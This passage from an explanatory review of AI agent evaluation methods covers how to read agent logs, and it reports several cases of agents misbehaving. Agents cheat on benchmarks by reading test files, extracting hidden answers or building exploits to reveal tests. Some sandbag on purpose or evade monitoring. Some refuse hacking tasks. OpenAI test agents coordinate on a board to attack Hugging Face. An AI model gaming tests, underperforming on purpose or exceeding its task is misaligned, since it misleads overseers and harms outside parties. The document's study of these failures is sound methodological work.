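A few results, even clean ones, are weak evidence of an agent's success rate. One success shows only that the rate is above zero. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, because an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty.

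### Successes that depend on a shortcut

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, distinguish between finding a leaked solution and exploiting a weakness in the grader. They searched for both in old evaluation logs from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where they work. In 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, agents succeeded by finding the answers or walkthroughs online. In another test, agents were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability, but in 4.8% of logs they got credit for crashing the server instead, which takes some skill but not the skill the test was meant to measure. Both figures are lower bounds.

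Kirgis and colleagues collect similar cases. Coding agents found the fix in later versions of a program, stored in its change history. Web research agents came across the benchmark's dataset, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark, and copied the answers. One agent was told to run scripts to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper, but it produced its answer by reading text files instead.

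According to Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, a score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent needed that capability to succeed. They look for three things in the records: a shortcut that was available, evidence that the agent used it, and credit from the grader for the result. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it hasn't inflated its score. Where a comparison exists, such as a second run without the shortcut, they measure the inflation as

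$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. In their paired comparisons, $G$ ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Such pairs exist only where somebody has already found a shortcut, so these figures don't describe a typical run.

One case from Shao and colleagues is harder to classify. An agent had to construct a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The best solution, with 60 comparisons, was already public, and the agent wrote it out without any recorded search and received full marks. Shao and colleagues count the result as misleading. It is poor evidence that the agent can discover such networks, but decent evidence that it can supply one to somebody who needs it.

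Some people would go further and count any success, however the agent achieved it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the setting changed slightly. Their reply is strong when the agent copied a leaked answer, because a customer's problem won't come with one. It is weaker when the agent found an unexpected but legitimate method that would work again.

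Agents also take shortcuts in runs that look successful. Bühler and colleagues ran three models three times on each of 77 tasks, then examined the system logs for the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed. In six combinations, the agent had read the benchmark's test files in at least one run, and in two it had reused the reference solution instead of working out the answer.

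All of these cases involved one of the three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had 27 of the 88 combinations. Six to eight of its 27 apparently reliable successes are therefore doubtful, which an average over all three models would hide. But reading a test file doesn't prove that the agent needed it, and the researchers flagged a combination even if the agent did so in only one run. Rerunning those tasks without access to the test files would show how much the files helped.

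In 14 combinations, the agent ignored some or all of the guidance files supplied with the task. One task was to find the fabricated references in a bibliography, and the guidance recommended checking each reference's DOI, the code that identifies a publication. In one run, the agent noticed that three entries had odd-looking DOIs, searched for their titles without finding a clear match, and declared them fabricated. It passed all nine tests, so it didn't need the guidance for this bibliography. The run is weaker evidence that the agent can check references in general, because it might have missed a real title with a wrong but ordinary-looking DOI.

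An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it succeeds. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat in its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. These rates count detected attempts, not runs wrongly scored as successes. UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheating in those results. Asking the models whether they had cheated would not have been a good substitute for reading the transcripts, since they didn't reliably admit it.

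### Failures with another explanation

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs of agents operating websites and desktop programs, all of which five benchmarks had graded as failures. They judged 15.3% of the grades to be wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result. In seven more, the task was broken. One was a question about the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

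Error rates differed by benchmark. WebArena's graders wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, while the audit found no wrong grades among 24 runs from WorkArena. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they can't say how many passing grades were wrong. A benchmark that wrongly passes some runs and wrongly fails others may still have a roughly correct average, because the errors offset each other.

Kirgis and colleagues describe scoring errors that affected particular models. A bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Answers can also go out of date. More than half of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a web benchmark, changed within a year.

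Broken or missing tools account for many other failures. In some evaluations, tool errors occur in more than half of the failed tasks. The research organisation Transluce improved an agent's results on hacking tasks by 10% by installing missing Python packages. An agent with network access might have installed them itself, so such a failure isn't always the evaluator's fault. The log should show whether the agent could have worked around the problem and whether it tried.

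Refusals are easy to mistake for inability if nobody reads the transcripts. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks, ten per model on each task. One model, called B4 in the paper, refused the task in about 30% of its attempts, often by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't tried.

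The damage depends on how the refusals were distributed across tasks. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If B4 had refused at random in 30% of attempts, it would have refused all ten attempts at a given task with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, so almost no task would have gone untried. But the refusals probably clustered on certain tasks. The researchers plotted attempts at ten tasks that no model solved, and in seven of them B4 ran hardly any commands.

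Other models started the task and then gave up, for example by asking the user for help or declaring it impossible. These runs are harder to interpret. The agent may have stopped because it had run out of ideas, in which case the failure does reflect a lack of ability.

Token budgets also limit performance. UK AISI capped each of those attempts at 2.5 million tokens. In other cyberattack tests that Kirgis and colleagues cite, performance kept improving with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million. A run that stopped early is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't break into a certain kind of system, but the cap is not a problem if the claim is only about what the agent can do with 2.5 million tokens. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, add that opportunities to revise work can also make a substantial difference, so those belong in the claim too.

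An agent can also fail on purpose. In tests by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that very good answers to physics questions would be penalised, so it should get some wrong. In other runs, it considered doing this and then answered honestly, so such reasoning doesn't prove that a particular failure was deliberate. A failure may also be deliberate when the record shows no such reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes underperformed without being caught when told to evade monitoring. If an agent fails easy tasks but solves hard ones of the same kind, the failures are worth investigating, although a broken task would produce the same pattern.

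### Half of the airline tasks

The airline customer-service test mentioned earlier gives an idea of how much flawed tasks can matter. Kirgis and colleagues used it to study 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had to help simulated customers. The score, called pass^5, is the estimated probability that an agent solves a task in five attempts out of five. For an agent that solved $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts at a task, the estimate is

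$$\binom{c}{5} \Big/ \binom{n}{5},$$

which the researchers average over the tasks. With exactly five attempts, one wrong grade is enough to turn a full score for the task into zero.

The researchers first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% across all the agents, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. A strong agent may do badly on a flawed task because it follows the instructions. They used these cases to write criteria, had two language models apply them to failed runs, and then checked every task by hand.

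In nine of the 25 faulty tasks, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to make a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a date of birth that differed between the answer key and the database.

The average score of 20.8% on all 50 tasks is 48% lower than the 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which is why the paper describes performance as under-elicited by nearly 50%. But the two averages cover different tasks. If $x$ is the average score on the flawed half, then

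$$0.5 \times 40.0 + 0.5 \times x = 20.8,$$

so $x$ is 1.6%. The agents scored almost nothing on the flawed tasks, and removing them was bound to nearly double the average. This is good evidence that the benchmark understated what the agents could do. It doesn't show that they would solve 40% of the flawed tasks if somebody repaired them.

The researchers also looked only for failures that should have been passes, so they could have missed a task that accepts wrong answers. Other readers would have dropped a slightly different set of tasks. A team at Amazon independently flagged 24, 20 of which were among the 25.

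Even the corrected score combines abilities that a reader of the logs can separate. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

### Bounds from a log

After explaining some of the failures, an evaluator has to decide how to count them. METR (2024) proposed guidelines for this, which it described as informed guesses that it had not yet tested. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a harness that cuts off the instructions, or a refusal on ethical grounds. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, fix it partway through the run and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success.

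A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR also allows for trade-offs, where an easy fix for one task might hurt performance on others. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

Counting a refused run as a success is generous, since nobody saw the agent do the task. It makes some sense for METR, which wants to avoid underestimating dangerous capabilities. But METR acknowledges that wrongly treating failures as spurious can produce an overestimate. An evaluator can report a lower and an upper bound instead of choosing a single rule.

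Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and passes 40, but the log shows that it used a shortcut in 6 of those passes. In 20 of the 60 failures, a fault in the environment or a refusal prevented a real attempt. The 100 runs therefore include 34 passes without a shortcut, 6 passes with one, 20 failures without a real attempt and 40 failures after a real attempt.

| Assumption | Calculation | Success rate |
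| --- | --- | --- |
| Take every grade as it stands | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Count shortcuts as failures and leave out blocked runs | 34 / 80 | 42.5% |
| No shortcut run or blocked run would have succeeded honestly | 34 / 100 | 34% |
| All of them would have succeeded honestly | (34 + 6 + 20) / 100 | 60% |

If the labels are right, between 34% and 60% of these runs would have succeeded with no obstacles and no shortcuts. The 42.5% estimate assumes that the agent would have succeeded as often in the blocked runs as it did honestly in the others, which may well be false. If it mostly refused the hardest tasks and would have solved only 10% of them, the estimate falls to 36%. The raw 40% is close to 42.5% only because the shortcuts happen to raise it while the blocked runs lower it.

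The bounds don't account for chance variation. If the runs are independent, the usual 95% interval is about 25% to 44% around the lower bound and 50% to 69% around the upper one. More runs would narrow these intervals, but they wouldn't close the 26-point gap between the bounds if the same faults remained. To close the gap, the evaluator has to repair the environment, deal with the refusals, remove the shortcut and rerun those 26 cases. If the reruns solved the task in 8 of the blocked cases and 3 of the shortcut cases, the estimate would be 45%.

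The bounds also depend on the accuracy of the labels, which needs its own check. If a second reader moved five ordinary failures into the blocked group, the upper bound would rise from 60% to 65%. The 60% bound does not limit what the agent could ever do, because some of the 40 ordinary failures might have been successes with better tools or a larger budget.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of how to count cheating can matter far more in a real evaluation than in this example. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted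 hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

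The same runs therefore give figures that differ by a factor of more than 20. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol is roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, under the standard rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol's time horizon is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

Counting cheating attempts as failures is cautious, but it can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Excluding them biases the estimate unless the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve honestly. If it cheats mainly when the honest method is too hard, excluding those runs makes it look more capable. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which helps explain the very wide interval.

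METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the published post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator using the same tasks and rule could get a different figure.

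### Partial progress

A failed run can still show what an agent can do. UK AISI describes a hacking task that was impossible to solve honestly because of a configuration mistake. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The log contains clear evidence that the model could write such code and find somewhere to run it.

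More often, evaluators divide a task into steps and record how far the agent got. If $r_k$ is the share of runs that complete step $k$ among those that completed all the earlier steps, the overall success rate is

$$P(\text{success}) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_K.$$

Suppose an agent has to find the faulty file, find the fault, write a correct fix, and then repair the records that the fault has already damaged. Of 100 runs, 90 complete the first step, 72 the second, 36 the third and none the fourth. The agent never finishes the job, so it would be wrong to call it half capable because it completes 49.5% of the steps on average. It is more useful to know where it gets stuck. Without the last step, the same agent might succeed about 36% of the time.

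An evaluator can test the last step separately by starting copies of the agent from a state in which the first three steps are complete. If the copies succeed, the agent can repair the records, and its earlier work must have caused the original failure, perhaps by cluttering its context or leaving too few tokens. If the copies also fail, the step is probably too hard for the agent, unless the environment blocks it. In web tasks, for example, many agents get stuck on pop-ups or CAPTCHAs, puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

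Partial scores can understate or overstate what an agent can do. The evaluator chooses the steps, usually from the solution a person would use, so an agent that takes another route can get little credit for good work. An agent can also complete easy steps without any prospect of finishing. In SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, some agents wrote tests for their own code. Kirgis and colleagues report that this was associated with better intermediate results but not better final ones. However, so few agents solved a whole problem that a benefit to final results would have been hard to detect.

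Passing a task's tests can be only partial progress on a longer job. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Many of the rejected solutions had problems with code quality or readability, or didn't follow the project's standards. They fixed the bug, but someone would still have had to rewrite the code before anyone could use it.

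## How logs become measurements, and the errors on the way

The invented agent wrote in its notes that one file was to blame, then edited another. To find out how often agents do that, an evaluator needs hundreds of runs, more than anyone can read closely. A detector, which is either a program or a language model, therefore reads the logs and labels each run, and the evaluator counts the labels. The rate depends on what the agents did, how the detector assigns labels, and which runs left a usable log.

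Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a procedure for this work:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the logs in a database.
3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the purpose into a question that a log can answer.
5. Build a detector, which they call a scanner.
6. Compare its labels with labels from people.
7. Use the results.

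At step 4, "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did it fail because a tool was missing?", which a search for "command not found" can help answer. For the invented run, the question might be whether the agent's first edit after a note changes a file other than the one blamed in the note. A simple program can detect this, but it will also flag agents that changed their minds for a good reason.

In the paper's example, agents did worse than expected on hacking tasks, and some of the low-scoring logs contained refusals. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed many other refusals because models word them differently. The researchers had a language model read whole logs and sort them into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first, the model sometimes continued the hacking task in the log instead of grading the log.

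They report an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples for whether a refusal occurred. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flags that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A perfect detector scores 1. This detector's task was fairly easy, since people seldom disagree about what counts as a refusal. It is also unclear which model got the score, because the paper names GPT-5 as the detector and then credits Sonnet 4. This matters because the researchers advise revalidating a detector whenever its model changes. They also used the validation results to broaden one category and then tested the new version on the same set, so the second test was not independent.

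Several tools help with parts of this procedure. Inspect Scout runs detectors over large sets of logs and compares their labels with human labels. Docent lets people explore logs by asking a language model about them. Transect, which Pilditch and colleagues built on Inspect Scout, puts labels, token use and sub-agents' activity on one timeline, so readers can follow a very long run and trace any label to its source.

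### Checking the records first

A complete log can still give wrong totals. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes agent logs that split each message into several records and repeated the message's token count in every one. Adding up the records inflated input tokens by up to 3.49 times. An evaluator who used those totals to estimate an agent's effort would have been badly wrong, and nothing in the totals would have looked odd. Counting each message's tokens once fixes the problem.

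It also helps to check that every tool call has a result. In their logs, 3,669 of 3,671 calls did, and the other two came at the end of a file, where the record stopped before a result arrived. Their software also counts the lines it can't read, so that a damaged log isn't mistaken for a short one.

Researchers find other problems only by reading the logs. Dubois and colleagues mention that in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the agent a folder path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that this revealed to the agent that it was being tested.

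### When an agent corrects its tool silently

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested detectors in a setting where the researchers knew what had happened. Eight models solved arithmetic word problems with a calculator, in up to 1,000 runs each. Each calculator result had a 15% chance of being wrong, and the models' instructions didn't mention this. The researchers logged both the true result and the one the calculator returned, then traced which value the agent used later.

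One detector recorded verification when an agent repeated an earlier calculation, but agents often corrected the calculator's errors without repeating anything. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6 and got the right answer, but the detector recorded no verification.

These silent replacements made up between 10% and 85% of the faults for which the software could determine what happened to the wrong value. Mistral Large 3 had the highest share. It repeated a calculation in 6 of its 660 completed runs, but used the wrong value in only 23 of its 237 such faults. Mistral usually catches its calculator's mistakes, but an evaluator who relied on the verification detector would conclude that it almost never does.

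The verification detector also made the opposite error, because an agent stuck in a loop repeats its calculations too. One of the researchers reviewed some of the runs by hand, and the reported counts imply the following results for 81 of them:

| | Reviewer found verification | Reviewer found none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector found verification | 4 | 12 |
| Detector found none | 2 | 63 |

The detector agreed with the reviewer in 67 of 81 runs, or 83%, which sounds decent. However, only 4 of its 16 flags were right, and a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed in 75 runs, or 93%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

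$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.827 - 0.758}{1 - 0.758} \approx 0.29.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ten of the 14 disagreements came from nemotron-3-ultra, which often looped. In the larger experiment, the same model had the most runs with an apparent check, so some of what looked like care was probably repetition.

Even a good verification detector would measure different rates on different tasks. Three models repeated 41% to 70% of the faulty calculations in arithmetic tasks, but none when they used the same calculator for chemistry questions. The chemistry agents also looked up molecular energies, and they used a wrong energy in 681 of 702 cases. They could hardly have worked out those energies themselves, so a verification rate from arithmetic is a poor guide to how an agent treats a tool it can't check.

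### How well models read logs

A language model can recognise behaviour that a fixed rule misses, but it may also misread a long log. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, May 2025), the best-known test of this, tested eight models on 148 logs in which people had found 841 errors. The models had to give the location and type of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18.3% of the time on web research logs and 5.0% on coding logs, or about 11% overall. On the research logs, it got the location right 55% of the time, so it often located an error but got its type wrong.

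The task was difficult partly because the coding logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the eight models to process. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which uses the same logs, defines the score as the share of a model's reported errors that match a marked one, so a model could score well by reporting a few obvious errors and missing the rest.

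The 11% figure describes models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, though Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite it as a reason not to use models as judges. In October 2026, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested an even older model, GPT-4o, on 143 of the logs. The model came within two steps of the error in 18% of logs and never found the exact step. Always guessing the middle step would have been exactly right in 10% of the research logs and 3% of the coding logs. GPT-4o received only each step's name, status and attributes, so the result is better evidence that detectors should be compared with crude guesses than it is of what newer models can do.

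The form of the log can matter more than the choice of model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 simple questions about 12 real sessions, such as which files the agent had touched. Sonnet scored 0.48 when it read only the last part of the raw log, up to a length limit. Sonnet scored 0.87 and the smaller Haiku 0.85 when they read a short overview that an ordinary program had compiled from the whole log. The researchers wrote the questions to match the overview's contents, which favours the overview. Still, it makes sense to have a program count files and calls, and to use the model for what requires interpretation.

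Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the log, and advise making them cite the relevant lines. Any claim about what a particular agent wrote or did needs an exact quotation, which a program can check against the log. But an accurate quotation doesn't prove that the label is right. An agent that writes "let me double-check" may not check anything, and a model reader can believe such statements too readily, as METR found when it investigated agents' message boards.

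Running a detector again shows whether its labels are stable, but not whether they are correct. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each of 580 outputs from an agent writing a research paper five times. All five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs. Only two outputs were labelled "hypothesising". The agent may rarely have formed hypotheses, or the detector may have missed them, because each output got only one label and a hypothesis may occupy one sentence of a longer output. More repetitions wouldn't settle which explanation is right, but people could label a sample of the outputs to check.

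### One step, two scores

Agent Step Value is a striking case of a measurement that is stable but depends on how the evaluator makes it. Some developers score each step of a run and use the scores to train agents. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Agent Step Value*, tested whether a step that looks helpful under one scoring method still looks helpful under another. Their agent answered 100 questions from the medical literature, taking 11 steps for each. Before and after every step, a scoring model gave probabilities to four possible answers. If $F$ is the log-odds of the correct answer, the value of the step is

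$$G = F(\text{after}) - F(\text{before}).$$

A positive $G$ means the step made the correct answer look more likely. In one method, the scoring model read the state of the agent's work. In the other, it also read a short text about that state that it had written in response to a separate request. The paper calls each complete scoring setup an evaluation channel.

In the paper's illustration, $F$ rises from −0.2 to 0.4 in one channel, so the step scores +0.6. In the other, $F$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the same step scores −0.4. In the experiment, the two channels gave different signs in 48.3% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses. Rescoring a step in the same channel changed the sign in only 0.3% of comparisons, so repeating the measurement in one channel would not have revealed the problem.

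A follow-up experiment suggests a cause. Before the agent had retrieved any evidence, 97 of the 100 added texts contained claims of support for at least one specific answer. Such claims can raise the score before retrieval, so real evidence seems to add little or even do harm. When Zhang and Li told the model that wrote the texts to use only explicit evidence, the claims disappeared, and the average value of the 65 retrievals that found something rose from −1.9 to +3.9.

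The follow-up used longer texts than the main experiment, so the same cause may not explain the 48.3%. All the steps came from one kind of agent doing one kind of task. Averaging the two channels wouldn't solve the problem, because when they disagree about a step, the choice of weights can determine whether the step looks helpful.

### Comparing the detector with people

A detector's error rates come from comparing its labels with human labels, so the human labels need checking too. In the 81-run comparison, the reviewer could see the detector's labels and often accepted all of a run's labels at once. Adeniji and colleagues therefore also asked two people to label 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing anyone else's labels.

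The two people agreed on every final answer, but their kappa on verification was only 0.29. On individual faults, they agreed in 32 of 35 cases on which value the agent had used next, but in only 24 of 42 on whether it had silently replaced the wrong value. Some of the disagreement came from unclear boundaries, such as whether a replacement is still silent if the agent repeats the calculation.

When a label takes judgement, a second reader should label the same logs without seeing the first reader's labels or the detector's. If the readers disagree often, the evaluator should revise the label's definition before calculating the detector's accuracy. It often helps to ask about something the log shows more directly, such as "Which value did the agent use next?" instead of "Did the agent notice the error?"

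The hand-checked sample also has to include runs that the detector didn't flag. Reading only the flagged runs shows what share of the flags are correct, but not how many cases the detector missed. Evaluators usually read a larger share of the flagged runs, since real cases are more common there, and then have to correct for that. Adeniji and colleagues did so when they checked their detector of silent replacements. Depending on which person they compared it with, its precision was 75% or 87% and its recall was about 71% or 50%. The shares of silent replacement above are therefore approximate, although they differ between models by much more than these errors would explain.

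### From flags to a rate

Suppose a detector looks for runs in which the agent acted against its own note, and flags 80 of 1,000. Its sensitivity, another name for recall, is 0.80, so it flags 80% of the runs where this happened. Its specificity is 0.95, so it correctly leaves 95% of the other runs unflagged. If $p$ is the true rate, the expected share of flagged runs is

$$f = p \times 0.80 + (1 - p) \times 0.05.$$

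Solving for $p$ gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.75} = 4\%.$$

So about 40 of the 1,000 runs are real cases, and the detector flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the other 960 runs, or 5%. Only 32 of its 80 flags (40%) are correct, even though it correctly clears 95% of the ordinary runs. If half of all runs were real cases, 94% of the same detector's flags would be correct. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a precision or F1 score from a test set where the behaviour is common will hold where the behaviour is rare.

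The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Correct flags among the 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 6.5% | 52 |
| 0.95 | 4.0% | 32 |
| 0.93 | 1.4% | 11 |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0 |

The evaluator also has to estimate the specificity and sensitivity, which adds uncertainty to the result. If $Se$ is the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

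$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f) + (1-\hat p)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Sp) + \hat p^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Se)}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}.$$

If the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, the 95% interval would be about 1.8% to 6.2%. If the error rates are estimated from 50 real cases and 200 ordinary runs that people have labelled, the upper end rises to 8.5% and the lower end falls below zero, so the evaluator can't rule out that agents never act against their notes. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the specificity, so labelling more ordinary runs would narrow the interval most.

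When the behaviour is this rare, it is often better to read the flagged runs themselves. Suppose a person reads all 80 and confirms 32, then reads 200 of the 920 unflagged runs at random and finds two more cases. The estimated total is

$$32 + 920 \times \frac{2}{200} \approx 41,$$

with a 95% interval of roughly 34 to 65 cases among the 1,000 runs. That takes 280 readings instead of 250 and gives a much more useful answer, provided that the reader makes few mistakes.

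Any published rate needs a hand-checked sample, and comparing models requires one for each model. Suppose a second model also acts against its notes in 4% of runs, but its writing style confuses the detector, lowering specificity to 0.90. The detector would flag 12.8% of its runs. Correcting that figure with the first model's error rates would give 10.4%, more than twice the true rate. The looping model in the arithmetic experiment shows that a detector's errors can differ this much between models.

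These intervals also rely on the runs being independent, but repeated attempts at one task tend to have similar outcomes. Adeniji and colleagues ran each arithmetic problem twice and estimated how much a faulty first calculation lowered Gemma 4's accuracy. When they treated all runs as independent, the interval was 0.9 to 11.3 percentage points. When they grouped the two runs of each problem, it was −0.1 to 11.0, which includes zero.

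### Unfinished runs and missing text

Correcting for a detector's errors doesn't help with runs that ended too early. Statisticians call an observation censored if it ended before the outcome was known. In the arithmetic experiment, nemotron-3-ultra answered correctly in 83.1% of its runs, but in 95.3% of the runs that produced an answer. The step limit stopped 79 runs, and another 49 ended without an answer. Such runs distort capability scores and can hide behaviour that would have appeared later. If agents usually check their work at the end, a detector will find fewer checks when the step limit is low.

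Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before looking for refusals. This leaves the refusal rate unchanged only if refusals are as common in the removed runs as in the rest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are incomplete, and agents refuse in 30% of those but in 5% of the others. The true refusal rate is 7.5%, but an evaluator who drops the incomplete runs will report 5%.

It helps to find out why the runs ended. On the chemistry questions without deliberate faults, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy appears to be 52%, but it was 97% on the runs that the serving software handled correctly. In the other runs, the software failed when the model requested several lookups at once. Those failures probably removed many of the questions that need several lookups, so 97% may be too high for the full set. Mistral lost 34% of its arithmetic runs to server errors, nearly all before the calculator had returned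 anything. Errors that early can't have depended on whether the calculator was wrong, so they interfere less with measuring the effect of its faults.

The length of a run can also distort a comparison, even when no data are missing. Struggling agents make more calculations, so they are more likely to encounter a fault. For nemotron-3-ultra, runs with a fault were about 26 percentage points less accurate than runs without one. Adeniji and colleagues then compared runs by whether the first calculation was faulty, which depended only on chance, and the difference fell to 8.4 points.

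When a harness replaces part of an agent's context with a summary, a detector that reads only the final context can miss a note in the replaced text. A detector that reads the complete log can wrongly label the agent as having ignored a fact that was no longer in its context.

Hidden reasoning can make an agent look less attentive than it was. Adeniji and colleagues counted a replacement as silent only if the agent's next two pieces of text didn't mention the fault. If a provider withholds a model's reasoning, the model may have mentioned the fault in the withheld text, so its measured share of silent replacements is an upper bound. An evaluator who compared it with a model whose reasoning is visible might mistake a difference in what the providers disclose for a difference in behaviour.

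A detector needs a label for "can't tell" as well as "yes" and "no". Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing each label with its evidence, whether the detector's question applied to the run, whether something cut the run short, and any correction by a person. Their detector checked whether a wrong value had spread through a run. For nemotron-3-ultra, it at first returned "can't tell" in 56 of 155 cases. After they improved the detector, that number fell to 6 on the same logs. If they had recorded the undecided cases as "no", the improvement in the detector could have looked like a change in the agent.

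## Two investigations of agent message boards in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. The flag is a short piece of data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack.

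METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses these agents' reasoning text, actions and messages to try to reconstruct what they believed and wanted. In September, independent researchers attempted something similar for another group of OpenAI agents, which had posted on a public wiki, but the researchers did not have the agents' reasoning text. Neither team reports questioning the agents or replaying their runs.

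### The records METR had

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning text.

The researchers had to answer seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The researchers could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the reasoning text, so the report paraphrases some passages. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report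 notes it.

On the first two visits, the researchers worked with up to 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the researchers traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

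For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. When METR repeated the check, it found the exact step that wrote the message in 93 of 100 cases and the likely author in six more. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a little too strong, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of just under 95%, but coverage was clearly much better than before.

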